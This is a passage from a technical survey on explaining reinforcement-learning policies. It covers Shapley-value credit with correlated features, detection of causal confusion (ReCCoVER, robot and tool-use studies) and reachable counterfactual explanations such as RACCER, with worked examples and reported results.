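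Conditional filling-in can also give every feature the same credit on recorded data, whatever the model does. If each of a patient's feature values occurs nowhere else in the data, knowing any one of them identifies the patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal share. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this. Recording a car's speed to six decimal places would have the same effect. One can treat nearby values as equal, but the credits then depend on how close the values must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose that distance.

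One recommended method replaces unknown features with their values from a chosen reference case, called the baseline. If the baseline is (left, 2) and the policy uses only the arrow, direction gets a credit of 1 and distance gets 0 for the right turn at the first sign. These credits explain why the car turned right at this sign when it turned left in the baseline case. But the calculation still needs the policy's output at (right, 2) and (left, 10).

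Critics of marginal filling-in object to such states. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) point out that, with census data, the method can combine "never married" with "husband". *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues that splicing data this way is justified only if all features are independent. A model never trained on such inputs may produce any output for them. According to *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), researchers have manipulated explanations by building models that differ from the original only on unrealistic inputs.

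Beechey and colleagues share this objection. They consider a policy's response to an undefined state uninterpretable. They also doubt the value of guaranteeing zero credit for unused features, because a neural network usually uses every input to some degree. This second point is weaker, because marginal filling-in would still usually give a barely used feature close to zero credit, whereas conditional filling-in might give it half.

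The complaint about impossible states is stronger, but its strength depends on the case. A husband who has never married is impossible, but anyone can put up a sign with a right arrow and 2 miles. The claim that a policy uses only the arrow is a claim about what the car would do at such a sign, because the policies agree everywhere else. Finding out whether the car uses the distance therefore means considering states it has never visited. Marginal credits are more useful as a warning if those states can occur after the environment changes, as in Pong with the lazy opponent. Conditional credits are the right choice for showing which parts of a familiar scene would let an observer predict the action, but they don't distinguish a false cue from a real one if the two always coincide.

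Frye and colleagues described marginal filling-in as the standard in 2019, whereas *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional filling-in as the standard. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for the conditional version, warns that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent. In reinforcement learning, Beechey and colleagues found in 2023 that earlier researchers had simply applied SHAP to policies or value functions, for instance in controlling traffic lights and power grids, so the credits those researchers published assume independent features. Some of them also averaged the numbers that label separate actions. If 1 means left, 2 straight on and 3 right, a car that turns left half the time and right half the time has an average of 2 and would appear to drive straight on.

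### Adding what causes what

Knowledge of the world can break the tie between two dependent features if one causes the other. Neither half of the road sign causes the other, since both result from where the car is. In the earlier traffic light example, a car always follows a driver who stops at red lights, so the red light causes the car ahead to stop. Suppose the following car makes half of its decisions at the light when the light is red and the car ahead has stopped, and half when the light is green and the car ahead is moving.

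The asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues drop the symmetry axiom and keep the other three. Instead of giving every order of the features the same weight, the user chooses a weight w(O) for each order O:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{O}w(O)\,\bigl[v(B_i(O)\cup\{i\})-v(B_i(O))\bigr],$$

where B_i(O) contains the features that come before i. If one allows only orders in which causes come before their effects, the red light gets credit for everything one can infer from it, and the stopped car gets only what it adds after that. One can also put effects first, which favours the immediate cause of the action. The user doesn't need a complete causal model, and if nothing is known about causes, all orders count equally again.

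In their census experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. The two values differ because sex helps predict later features, including occupation and working hours. The large asymmetric value is informative about the data, but it doesn't show that the network would respond to a change in the entry for sex alone.

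*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses interventions instead of changing the order. To find what a red light contributes, one imagines turning the light red, which makes the car ahead stop too. Janzing and colleagues' intervention would change only the program's input for the light and leave the car ahead as it was. The causal version divides each feature's credit into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other features it changes. Marginal credits contain only direct effects.

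The methods assign the following credits for braking at a red light behind a stopped car. Each pair lists the light's credit first and the credit for the car ahead second. All rows except the marginal and causal ones use conditional filling-in.

| Method | Policy uses only the light | Policy uses only the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
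| Asymmetric, causes first | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Asymmetric, effects first | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Causal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Asymmetric values give the same result for both policies, so the user's choice of order determines which feature gets the credit. If causes come first, the traffic light gets the credit even when the car ignores lights and brakes only for stopped cars. That is correct if one wants to trace the braking back to its origin, but it would hide a dangerous fault from an engineer.

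The causal values do separate the policies. If the policy uses only the car ahead, the light's 0.25 is entirely indirect and the car's 0.25 is entirely direct. However, using the method requires knowing how the features affect each other, and a wrong assumption would lead to wrong credits. For the road sign, where neither half causes the other, the causal credits equal the marginal ones. Beechey and colleagues suggest causal orderings as a possible extension of SVERL but have not developed it.

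### One player for the whole sign

A simpler solution is to treat the whole sign as one player instead of dividing the credit between its two readings. The probability of the right turn is ½ without the sign and 1 with it, so the sign receives 0.5. Conditional and marginal filling-in give the same result, and neither combines half of one sign with half of another. A passenger who asks why the car turned right may be satisfied with the answer "because of the sign".

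Grouping works only if someone can tell which features belong together and the group means something to the reader. It can't show which half of the sign the policy uses. The groups must also be independent of each other, or the same problem returns between them.

Grouping features can also change the credit given to features outside the group. In the parliament with 49, 49 and 2 seats, each party has a Shapley value of one third. If the two large parties merge, they can pass any vote alone, so their combined value rises from two thirds to 1 and the small party's falls from one third to 0. Readers of a grouped attribution therefore need to know how the features were grouped.

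### Why one action and not another

Some questions compare two actions, such as why the car turned right rather than left. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, propose counterfactual Shapley values for this purpose. Their characteristic function is the difference in expected return between the best action a* and an alternative a:

$$v(C)=Q^C(s_C,a^*)-Q^C(s_C,a).$$

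Q^C comes from training a new agent that receives only the features in C, and v is set to zero when no features are known. The resulting credits measure how much each feature contributes to the advantage of a* over a.

Shi and colleagues tested this in a grid of nine squares where moving right is always best. In the corner square (0, 0), the ordinary credits for moving right are 3.2 for the first coordinate and 7.8 for the second. For the next best action, they are 3.2 and 5.8. The counterfactual credits are 0.0 and 2.0, so the whole advantage of moving right comes from the second coordinate, the one that moving right changes.

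These numbers are the differences between the ordinary credits, as the linearity axiom guarantees. In all 27 comparisons that Shi and colleagues list for this grid, subtracting the ordinary credits gives their result to within 0.1, and rounding explains the discrepancy. The method therefore adds a useful question but no information beyond the ordinary credits for each action.

The subtraction works only if both games have the same features as players. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a case in which linearity seems to fail. In their data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, except in one very rare case where both are 5. For that case, explaining the function y² with y as the only player gives y 22.5, and explaining the function x with x as the only player gives y nothing. Linearity would then suggest that y receives 22.5 for the sum y² + x, but conditional filling-in gives it only 13.25. If both features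 are players throughout, y receives 11.25 from the first function and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25.

Shi and colleagues train a new agent for each set of features, so the objection of Beechey and colleagues applies, and the credits partly describe those other agents. Comparing returns also can't explain a choice between equally good actions. At the first road sign, left and right both lead to a return of 8, so the counterfactual credits add up to zero, although the car always turns right. Explaining that choice requires comparing the actions' probabilities instead. With conditional filling-in, each half of the sign contributes 0.25 to turning right and −0.25 to turning left, so each accounts for 0.5 of the car's preference for the right turn.

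## A taxi and a traffic light: changing one feature to expose a false cue

When two features always occur together, only states outside the agent's normal experience can show which one it uses. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a program that creates such states by changing one feature at a time and measures how much reward the agent earns in them. The program looks for causal confusion, in which an agent bases its actions on a feature that merely accompanies the real reason to take them.

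### More information, worse driving

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described the problem in agents that copy an expert's recorded actions. Their example is the learner that brakes only when its brake light is already on. They imagine training the same network twice, once on the full view from the driver's seat and once with the dashboard covered. Both versions match the expert's recorded actions, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. They regard worse performance with more information as a telltale sign of causal confusion.

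The problem appears when the learner drives the car itself. The brake light then comes on only if the learner brakes, so a learner that waits for the light before braking never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five standard tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In Pong, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Learners that received this number predicted the expert's actions better on recordings held back from training, but scored less when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving simulation in which a network that knew the car's past positions predicted recorded actions better but collided about twice as often. A close match with recorded actions therefore doesn't rule out causal confusion, and such a match is also the usual test for surrogate policies.

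To find the right features, they trained one network to act as many policies, one for every subset of the features:

$$\pi_G(X)=f\bigl([X\odot G,\;G]\bigr).$$

Here X is the list of feature values, and G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the policy may use. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry sets the hidden features to zero. The network f also receives G, so it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is actually zero. With n features there are 2ⁿ policies, one for each subset. De Haan and colleagues then ran policies with different subsets and favoured the subsets that brought higher returns. In MountainCar and a hopping-robot task, tens of episodes were enough to identify the true causes.

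This search assumes that the same features matter throughout the task, but a feature can be a false cue in some states and important in others. Gajcin and Dusparic give a medical example. A system that assigns urgent care may learn that arm pain goes with heart attacks, and then send an ambulance to somebody with a minor arm injury. The system should ignore arm pain when a patient is having a heart attack, because the pain is only a side effect, but the pain is important for choosing the treatment when the patient has injured an arm.

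### How ReCCoVER works

ReCCoVER starts from a trained policy π and its value function, and checks the policy only in critical states, where the value function has a local peak. A state s is critical if

$$v^\pi(s)>v^\pi(s')\quad\text{for every state } s' \text{ that the agent can reach in one step.}$$

The value usually peaks just before a large reward and drops once the agent has collected it.

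This rule can leave out important decisions. In the pedestrian-crossing task, every reward is negative, so with γ = 1, every state can be followed by at least one state with a higher value. No state would be critical, and the program would never check why the car brakes.

For each critical state, the program forces one feature to a new value and leaves the others as they are. It doesn't check whether the agent could reach the resulting state, but it keeps only states that the agent has rarely encountered. If a state occurred n times in the agent's recorded runs, its novelty is 1/√n, or 1 if it never occurred. Gajcin and Dusparic set the threshold at 0.9, so they kept only states that had occurred at most once, since two occurrences lower the novelty to 0.71.

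The agent and policies trained on subsets of the features then each act from the altered state for a few steps. Gajcin and Dusparic build these policies like those of de Haan and colleagues, but train them by reinforcement learning. The program reports causal confusion if the agent's return is far below that of at least one of these policies.

### A false cue or an impossible task

A low return alone doesn't show that the agent is at fault, because changing a feature can make the task impossible. If the program moves a taxi's destination to a place that no road reaches, every taxi will fail. But if another policy succeeds from the same altered state, the task is still possible, and the agent caused the failure.

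Blüml and colleagues used people for the same purpose in their modified Atari games. People's scores rose in 13 of 15 games, so those modifications had not made the games harder. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the modification was a new maze, people's scores fell clearly, which makes the agents' failure there weaker evidence of a false cue. Unlike people's scores, policies trained on subsets can also help identify the false cue, because if a policy succeeds without a certain feature, that feature may be what misled the agent.

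This reasoning can fail in two ways. If every policy fails, the task may be impossible, or the right subset may be missing from the list. If one succeeds, hiding the feature may not be why. In the taxi experiment, the network for the subsets had twice as many hidden units as the agent's network and was trained with up to 320,000 stored steps of experience, compared with 10,000 for the agent's. It had to learn several policies at once, but it may still have handled unusual states better. A cleaner test would compare two policies from the same network that differ in only one feature.

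### A taxi that ignores the destination

In the first experiment, a taxi moves around a 5 × 5 grid, picks up a passenger and takes them to one of four stops. It receives −1 for each step, +10 for the pick-up and +20 for the drop-off. The state consists of the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location, the destination and a description of the passenger. Gajcin and Dusparic added the description, which is closely linked to the destination, as if everyone with a suitcase wanted to go to the station and everyone with a camera to the museum.

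A fault was deliberately introduced by replacing the destination in the taxi's input with random values during training. The taxi learned to rely on the description instead. Nobody would notice a problem as long as the description matched the destination.

The program found 16 critical states and created an average of 8.81 altered versions of each. It reported confusion in four of the states, one for each destination, where the taxi was at the right stop with the passenger on board. In the other 12, the taxi was about to pick up a passenger. The destination doesn't matter at that point, so the fault could do no immediate harm. The program therefore seems to have found the fault in every critical state where it mattered.

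Suppose the taxi is at the station with a passenger who has a suitcase and wants to get out there. Changing one feature at a time has these effects:

| Change | Right action | Confused taxi |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drop off | Drops off |
| The destination becomes the museum | Drive on | Drops off |
| The suitcase becomes a camera | Drop off | Drives on |

Changing only the destination doesn't change the taxi's action, which may suggest that the destination is irrelevant. It is irrelevant to this policy, but it is the most important feature for the task. Shapley values for the drop-off also fail to reveal the taxi's mistake. The destination receives zero with marginal filling-in and the same credit as the description with conditional filling-in. ReCCoVER can detect the mistake because it measures the return, which depends on the passenger's true destination.

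Changing the description should also have exposed the fault, because the confused taxi would then drive away from the right stop. Yet all the cases Gajcin and Dusparic report came from changing the destination, possibly because they recognise failure by a large negative reward, and driving away earns only −1 per step. A wrong drop-off presumably brings a larger penalty, although the paper doesn't list one. Each test lasted three steps, and in the standard layout of this game no taxi can deliver a passenger to another stop in that time. Without such a penalty, the confused taxi and a correct one would both have earned −3.

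### The car ahead at a red light

In the second experiment, the agent drives behind another car towards a goal and has to pass a traffic light. At each step it either moves forward or stays still. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step and +10 each for crossing the light correctly and reaching the goal. Hitting the other car or running a red light gives −10 and ends the episode. The agent's six features are its own position, the positions of the goal, the light and the other car, the colour of the light, and what the other car is doing.

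The other car obeys the light, so its behaviour normally reveals the colour. Gajcin and Dusparic deliberately introduced a fault by replacing the colour with random values during training, and the agent learned to follow the other car. The program found two critical states, one at the light and one a step before the goal, and created an average of 14 altered versions of each. It reported confusion at the light, in a version where the light is red but the other car drives on. The agent followed the car through the red light, while a policy without information about the other car's behaviour stopped.

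However, hiding this feature everywhere would be dangerous because the agent could hit a car that stops at a green light. The other car's behavior is therefore essential at a green light but misleading at a red one. A single importance score for the whole drive can't capture this difference, and no single subset of the features is right for every state.

Gajcin and Dusparic therefore trained a new agent that used different features in different places. At a red light it had to rely on the colour and ignore what the other car did, and everywhere else it had to do the reverse. ReCCoVER found no confusion in this agent, but that is weak evidence that the new choice of features solved the problem. During the new training, the other car sometimes ran red lights, which alone may have taught the agent not to follow it. ReCCoVER also found only one critical state instead of two. The paper doesn't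 identify it, and if it was the one next to the goal, ReCCoVER never checked the agent at the traffic light.

### Planted faults and few subsets

Gajcin and Dusparic call their work exploratory, and both tests were easier than a search for an unknown fault because they had planted the false cue themselves. They trained policies on only 4 of the 32 possible feature subsets in the taxi task and 3 of the 64 in the traffic task, and in each task one of those subsets left out only the false cue. Somebody who didn't know the fault might have to try every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

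The program also doesn't work out where the agent should use different features, so Gajcin and Dusparic looked through the altered states and picked out by hand the problem regions, such as "the passenger is on board" or "the agent is at a red light".

The filter for rare states is also less selective than it sounds. The standard taxi game has 500 states even without the description of the passenger, and the recorded runs contained only 920 steps. Many ordinary states will therefore have occurred at most once, and the filter would keep them along with the states that break a correlation.

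### Edits that should and should not change the action

Much of the recent research on causal confusion concerns robots that learn from demonstrations. Their controllers, called vision-language-action models, receive camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, test them by editing the input. Some edits should leave the action unchanged, such as adding an object that isn't in the way, and others should change it, such as naming a different object in the instruction. Let R be how strongly the robot responds to edits that should make no difference, and S the share of the required change that it makes when an edit calls for a new action. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the score is

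$$GF=\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}.$$

The score is high only if the robot responds to the right edits and ignores the rest. The confused taxi would score zero for the destination because it never reacts when the destination changes (S = 0).

Experiments with a real robot arm show why both parts are necessary. After the researchers removed the camera on its wrist, the robot reached for a distracting object in 12% of trials, down from 68%, but it also picked the requested object in only 48%, down from 88%. Across 36 trained models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well the models avoided failures in trials designed to provoke them, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. However, an expert has to demonstrate the right action both before and after an edit, so somebody must already know what the robot should respond to.

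A correlation in the training data makes a false cue possible, but it doesn't determine whether a policy will use it. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot models on the same data for two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. Several larger models attempted the task that belonged to the viewpoint instead of the one in the instruction, but a small model called SmolVLA never did.

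Gerigk and colleagues also found a way to predict the problem without running the robot. They checked whether the network's internal activity after a swap was closer to its usual activity for the instructed task or for the task associated with the viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot followed the viewpoint.

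### A false cue that hardly lowers the score

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, planted false cues in language models trained by reinforcement learning. Their agent could search the web or run Python code. It trained on 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 maths problems, for which code helps. In one experiment, every factual question began with a label that looked like a reference to a web index. They then tested the agent on new maths problems with and without the label. On one set of school-level problems, the label raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%.

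The agent still solved 83.0% of these problems with the label and 84.4% without it, because it could ignore the useless search results. ReCCoVER would probably miss this fault because it reports confusion only when the return falls far below that of another policy. Yang and colleagues found it by comparing the actions instead, which works here because they knew the label should make no difference.

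The researchers also tested an answer-format instruction as a cue, varying how often it appeared with factual questions. When 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, the cue raised searches on maths problems by 11.7 percentage points. At 70%, it had no effect. In other runs, the researchers attached labels suggesting Python to the maths problems, but these caused few needless Python calls. The agent had barely improved at maths during training, so it may not have learned a habit of calling Python that the labels could trigger. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

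### When the diagnosis blames the wrong feature

Correlated features can also mislead a program that looks for the cause of a failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulls a book off a shelf. It should pull horizontally if nothing lies on top of the book and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were correlated with a white background. The robot therefore often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when another book was on top, which made the top book fall. It succeeded in only 44% of trials.

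One existing method, Demo-SCORE, learned to distinguish failed from successful trials and apparently attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed. Another, Cupid, traced the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Rebalancing the demonstrations on that basis raised the success rate to 84%.

### Preventing the false cue

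The simplest way to keep an agent from relying on a false cue is to remove the cue from its input, as Delfosse and colleagues did with the opponent in Pong. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same with a variant of PPO whose policy and value function receive only the features that a person has marked as relevant, so that person must already know which features are false cues. The method would also fail in the traffic task, where the agent needs information about the other car's behavior at some moments and has to ignore it at others.

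Changing the training data makes the feature less reliable as a shortcut without removing it. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) breaks correlations between state features during training by varying the hidden factor behind them, though its tests covered only states with few features. In *PerturBot*, doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations raised the robot's success rate from 42% to 48% but barely changed its average score for using the right evidence (from 0.24 to 0.25). The new demonstrations contained the same correlations as the old ones. Adding distracting objects, more detailed instructions, and relabelled recordings of failed and random movements raised the success rate to 84%.

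Other methods change what the network learns from the same data. Gerigk and colleagues add a second network that predicts the task from the processed images, and train the robot's vision to make this prediction difficult, so that the instruction becomes a more reliable guide to the task than the images. *CofactVLA* (2026) runs a parallel calculation with the instruction hidden to isolate the influence of the images alone, then suppresses that influence. This raised a real robot's success rate in unfamiliar situations by 52.3 percentage points. Yang and colleagues reduced the reward by 0.5 for every tool call that another language model classified as unnecessary, and the needless searches almost disappeared.

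These methods address particular cues, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one kind of causal confusion also works for another. The main general remedy, to keep asking an expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, is expensive.

If an agent's own policy creates the correlation, the training method can help. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. An agent that always fetches the key first can tell from its location that it has the key, and may learn to ignore the key itself. Even when the agent moves at random, it has the key on 83% of its visits to the square by the door. When it chooses the best action 90% of the time, this rises to 99.9%.

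Many training methods strengthen an action in proportion to the return that follows it. Moving towards the door brings a return of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the agent learns little from its rare visits without the key. Suau instead uses the advantage, which is the return minus the average return expected at that location. For an agent that usually chooses the best action, moving towards the door then has an advantage of 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it, so a single visit without the key has a large effect. In three small mazes, PPO agents trained this way also did well when Suau forced them off their usual paths, while agents trained on plain returns did poorly.

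PPO normally uses advantages, yet PPO agents developed bad habits in Suau and colleagues' earlier maze experiments. Suau suspected the cause was a common extra step that rescales the advantages in each batch of training data. Adding this step in the corridor task did make the agents fail when they started next to the door without the key.

To see what the agents had learned, Suau switched the feature representing the key on and off and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Agents trained on plain returns often barely reacted, just as the confused taxi doesn't react to a new destination. Suau could tell this was a fault only because it was already clear that the key matters.

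## Counterfactual states that the agent could have reached

ReCCoVER forces one feature to a new value, even if the agent could never reach the resulting state. This suits an engineer looking for a fault, but someone who asks why the agent didn't act differently may prefer an answer about situations that can arise. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) therefore considers only counterfactual states that the agent can reach through its own actions. Features that always change together in the environment also change together in these states, which makes the states believable but limits what they can reveal about the policy.

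### The nearest state with another action

Most methods look for the state closest to the present one in which the outcome differs. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the general form of this search. Applied to a policy π in state s, it is

$$s^{*}=\arg\min_{s'}\ d(s,s')\quad\text{such that}\quad \pi(s')\neq\pi(s),\quad s'\in\mathcal P,$$

where d is a distance and 𝒫 is an optional set of plausible states. Many methods also prefer states that differ in few features, because a reader can take in one change more easily than ten.

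*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) carries out this search exactly for small tasks. It measures the distance between two states by adding up the differences in numerical features, such as coordinates, and counting 1 for each categorical feature that changes, such as the passenger's stop. The program starts from the present state and works outwards one unit at a time, checking which action the policy takes in every state. In one example, a well-trained taxi stands beside its passenger and picks them up. The action changes if the taxi is moved by one square or the passenger to another stop, but not if the destination is changed to either of two other stops, which makes sense because the destination is irrelevant to a pick-up.

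Without the set 𝒫, the nearest state may be one that hardly ever occurs. *P²CE* (2026) gives the example of a credit-score explanation, which should not require someone to become a young person with large investments. Correlated features cause this problem even when each new value is ordinary by itself.

### How correlation changes the distance

Suppose a car's state includes its own speed and the speed of the car ahead. Across the visited states, both speeds are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The policy would act differently if the car's own speed rose by 1, and also if both speeds rose by 1. The Euclidean distance is 1 for the first change and √2 (about 1.41) for the second, so the usual search, which minimises this distance, returns the first.

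The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

$$d_M(s,s')=\sqrt{(s'-s)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s'-s)},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, which for standardised features contains their correlations. The costs are now:

| Change | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
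|---|---|---|
| Own speed +1 | 1 | √(1/0.19) ≈ 2.29 |
| Both speeds +1 | 1.41 | √(0.2/0.19) ≈ 1.03 |
| Own speed +1, other speed −1 | 1.41 | √(3.8/0.19) ≈ 4.47 |

The ranking reverses because the two speeds usually rise together. When the car's own speed rises by 1, the other speed rises by 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of √0.19, or about 0.44. Leaving the other speed unchanged is therefore about two standard deviations from the expected change, while raising it by 1 is very close to that change.

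When features are correlated, a counterfactual that changes only a few of them is less plausible, while one that changes them together is harder to interpret. A reader told that "the car would have braked if it and the car ahead had both been faster" doesn't know which speed the policy responds to.

The Mahalanobis distance also measures the change, not how typical the resulting state is. Suppose the car is unusually slow, with a speed of −1, behind a car of average speed. Raising its speed by 1 still gives a distance of 2.29, although the result is the most typical state. A method meant to find typical states has to check the resulting state separately.

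### Likely states can still be out of reach

In the standard taxi game, a wall separates the bottom-left square from the square to its right. Two states with the taxi in these squares can share every feature except one coordinate, which differs by 1. Both states are ordinary, but getting from one to the other takes five actions, because the taxi has to drive two squares up, one to the right and two down.

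Now suppose the passenger on board wants to go to the museum instead of the station. This state also differs in only one feature and is just as common, but no sequence of actions leads to it during the trip, because the taxi can't change the passenger's destination. Neither kind of distance accounts for walls or for what the agent can control.

Gajcin and Dusparic argued in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that researchers can't adopt the definition of a counterfactual explanation used for classifiers unchanged, because an agent acts in sequence and pursues goals. RACCER is their later attempt at a definition based on actions.

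### What RACCER measures

RACCER looks for a sequence of actions A that leads from the present state s to a state s′ in which the policy takes the action a′ the user asked about. It scores each sequence on three measures, all of which should be low:

$$R=\text{number of actions in }A,\qquad F=1-\prod_{i}P(a_i\mid s_i),\qquad S=1-P\bigl(\pi(s')=a'\bigr).$$

R is reachability, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. F, which Gajcin and Dusparic call fidelity, is low if the agent would be likely to take these actions. The softmax function turns the agent's estimates of the return for each action into the probabilities P(a_i | s_i). S, stochastic uncertainty, is low if the agent will probably still choose a′ on arrival, even though chance events may change the environment on the way.

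F is included because an explanation can be misleading even when it uses a reachable state. Suppose an agent can open a door with a red or a blue key and strongly prefers the blue one. The explanation "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" may be true, but it gives the wrong idea of how the agent behaves.

The total loss is a weighted sum, L = αR + βF + γS, with equal weights in the experiments. Suppose a user asks why an agent didn't shoot a dragon, and the reason is that a tree was in the way. The agent could reach a state in which it would shoot by chopping down the tree. This takes one action out of a maximum of 20, the agent has a 60% chance of choosing it, and the shot is possible afterwards in 9 of 10 simulations. If R is divided by 20, the loss is 0.05 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.55. The agent could also go around the tree in three moves, each of which it has a 30% chance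 of choosing, and the shot is then always possible. The loss for this route is 0.15 + (1 − 0.3³) + 0, or about 1.12, so RACCER would show the state in which the tree is gone.

RACCER penalizes long routes twice, because each extra action raises R and also multiplies the probability in F by a number below 1. The probabilities are also spread more evenly across actions than the agent's real choices. If only two actions are available and their estimated returns differ by 1, the formula gives the worse one a probability of 27%, although a trained DQN agent that always takes the best action would never choose it. If only F counted, RACCER would come close to forecasting when the agent will next do what the user asked about.

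### Searching the tree of actions

The program builds a tree with the present state at its root. Each branch is an action, and each node is a state that the environment actually produces when the agent takes that action. In each of 300 rounds, the program walks down from the root, at each node n choosing the action with the highest value of

$$Q(n,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}},$$

where Q(n, a) is high if the states found so far behind that action have a low loss, N(n) counts visits to the node and N(n, a) counts how often the program has chosen the action there. The square root is large for actions it has rarely tried, so the constant C determines how much it explores.

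At the end of the branch, the program tries every available action, scores the new states and passes their scores back up the tree. It estimates S by running each sequence ten times. Finally, it discards every state in which the policy doesn't choose a′ and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss, along with the actions that lead to it.

### A dragon and a frozen lake

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER in two small tasks. In Stochastic GridWorld, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid has to shoot a dragon from the same row or column, with nothing in between. Trees and walls in the middle column can block the shot. The agent can chop them down, with a larger penalty for walls, but they may reappear. In Frozen Lake, the agent walks to a goal across a grid where icy squares sometimes stop it from moving.

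They compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which Huber, Demmler and colleagues introduced in 2023. That method sorts recorded states by the action the agent takes and trains a neural network to translate a state from one group into another, without using the rules of the environment. The results for fully trained agents were:

| Measure | GridWorld: GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
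|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a state | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| State is realistic | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent takes the requested action there | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Reachability R | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Fidelity F | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Stochastic uncertainty S | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

Much of RACCER's lead follows from its design, since it minimises the last three measures and throws away states with the wrong action. Still, in Frozen Lake the agent could reach almost none of GANterfactual-RL's states, even though all of them counted as realistic because a state only had to contain an agent and a goal. Gajcin and Dusparic gave the worst score, 1, to every state they couldn't find in a tree of up to 20 actions, and GANterfactual-RL's average was 1.0.

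RACCER found no answer for 123 of 500 questions in GridWorld. In 80 of these, a well-trained agent would never take the requested action, for example moving left when the dragon is at the far right. The other 43, or 8.6% of all the questions, were real failures. In Frozen Lake, RACCER failed on 5 of 400 questions, which is 1.25%, though the paper reports 0.0125%. When the agent had a tenth of the training, RACCER answered only 43.5% of the questions in Frozen Lake, and GANterfactual-RL's share of realistic states in GridWorld fell from 76% to 47%.

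Gajcin and Dusparic also recruited 153 people online, of whom 121 passed the attention checks. Participants saw ten GridWorld states for each of two agents, with the agent's action and two counterfactual states, and then predicted its action in ten new states without help. The 63 people who had seen RACCER's states were right 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for the 58 who had seen GANterfactual-RL's.

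This difference is statistically significant, but reachability may not have caused it. The researchers selected states whose counterfactuals were realistic, so impossible scenes can't explain the result. However, the agent took the requested action in only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's states, and the researchers don't mention removing the others from the study, so some participants may have received false information. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either method helped.

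One agent preferred cheap routes and the other preferred quick ones. Participants who saw RACCER's explanations chose the right agent for each purpose 53.17% of the time, compared with 58.62% for the others. Neither result was far from the 50% expected from guessing. Participants rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not significantly more trustworthy, reliable or actionable.

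### Reachable states in a bike-sharing network

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) moved to a larger task modelled on New York's bike-sharing system. An agent transfers bikes between five stations to avoid shortages. Its state has 38 features, including the stock and capacity of each station, the weather and the type of day.

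Two faster variants of RACCER, Advance and Rewind, replace the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm that improves a population of action sequences over several generations. Advance searches forward to find what could change in the future. Rewind goes back a number of steps and searches for different past actions that would have led to a different decision now. In 100 states where the choice of action mattered a lot, every method produced a counterfactual 99% of the time. The search was easier than in the first study because any different action was acceptable.

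| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 14 hours | Under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

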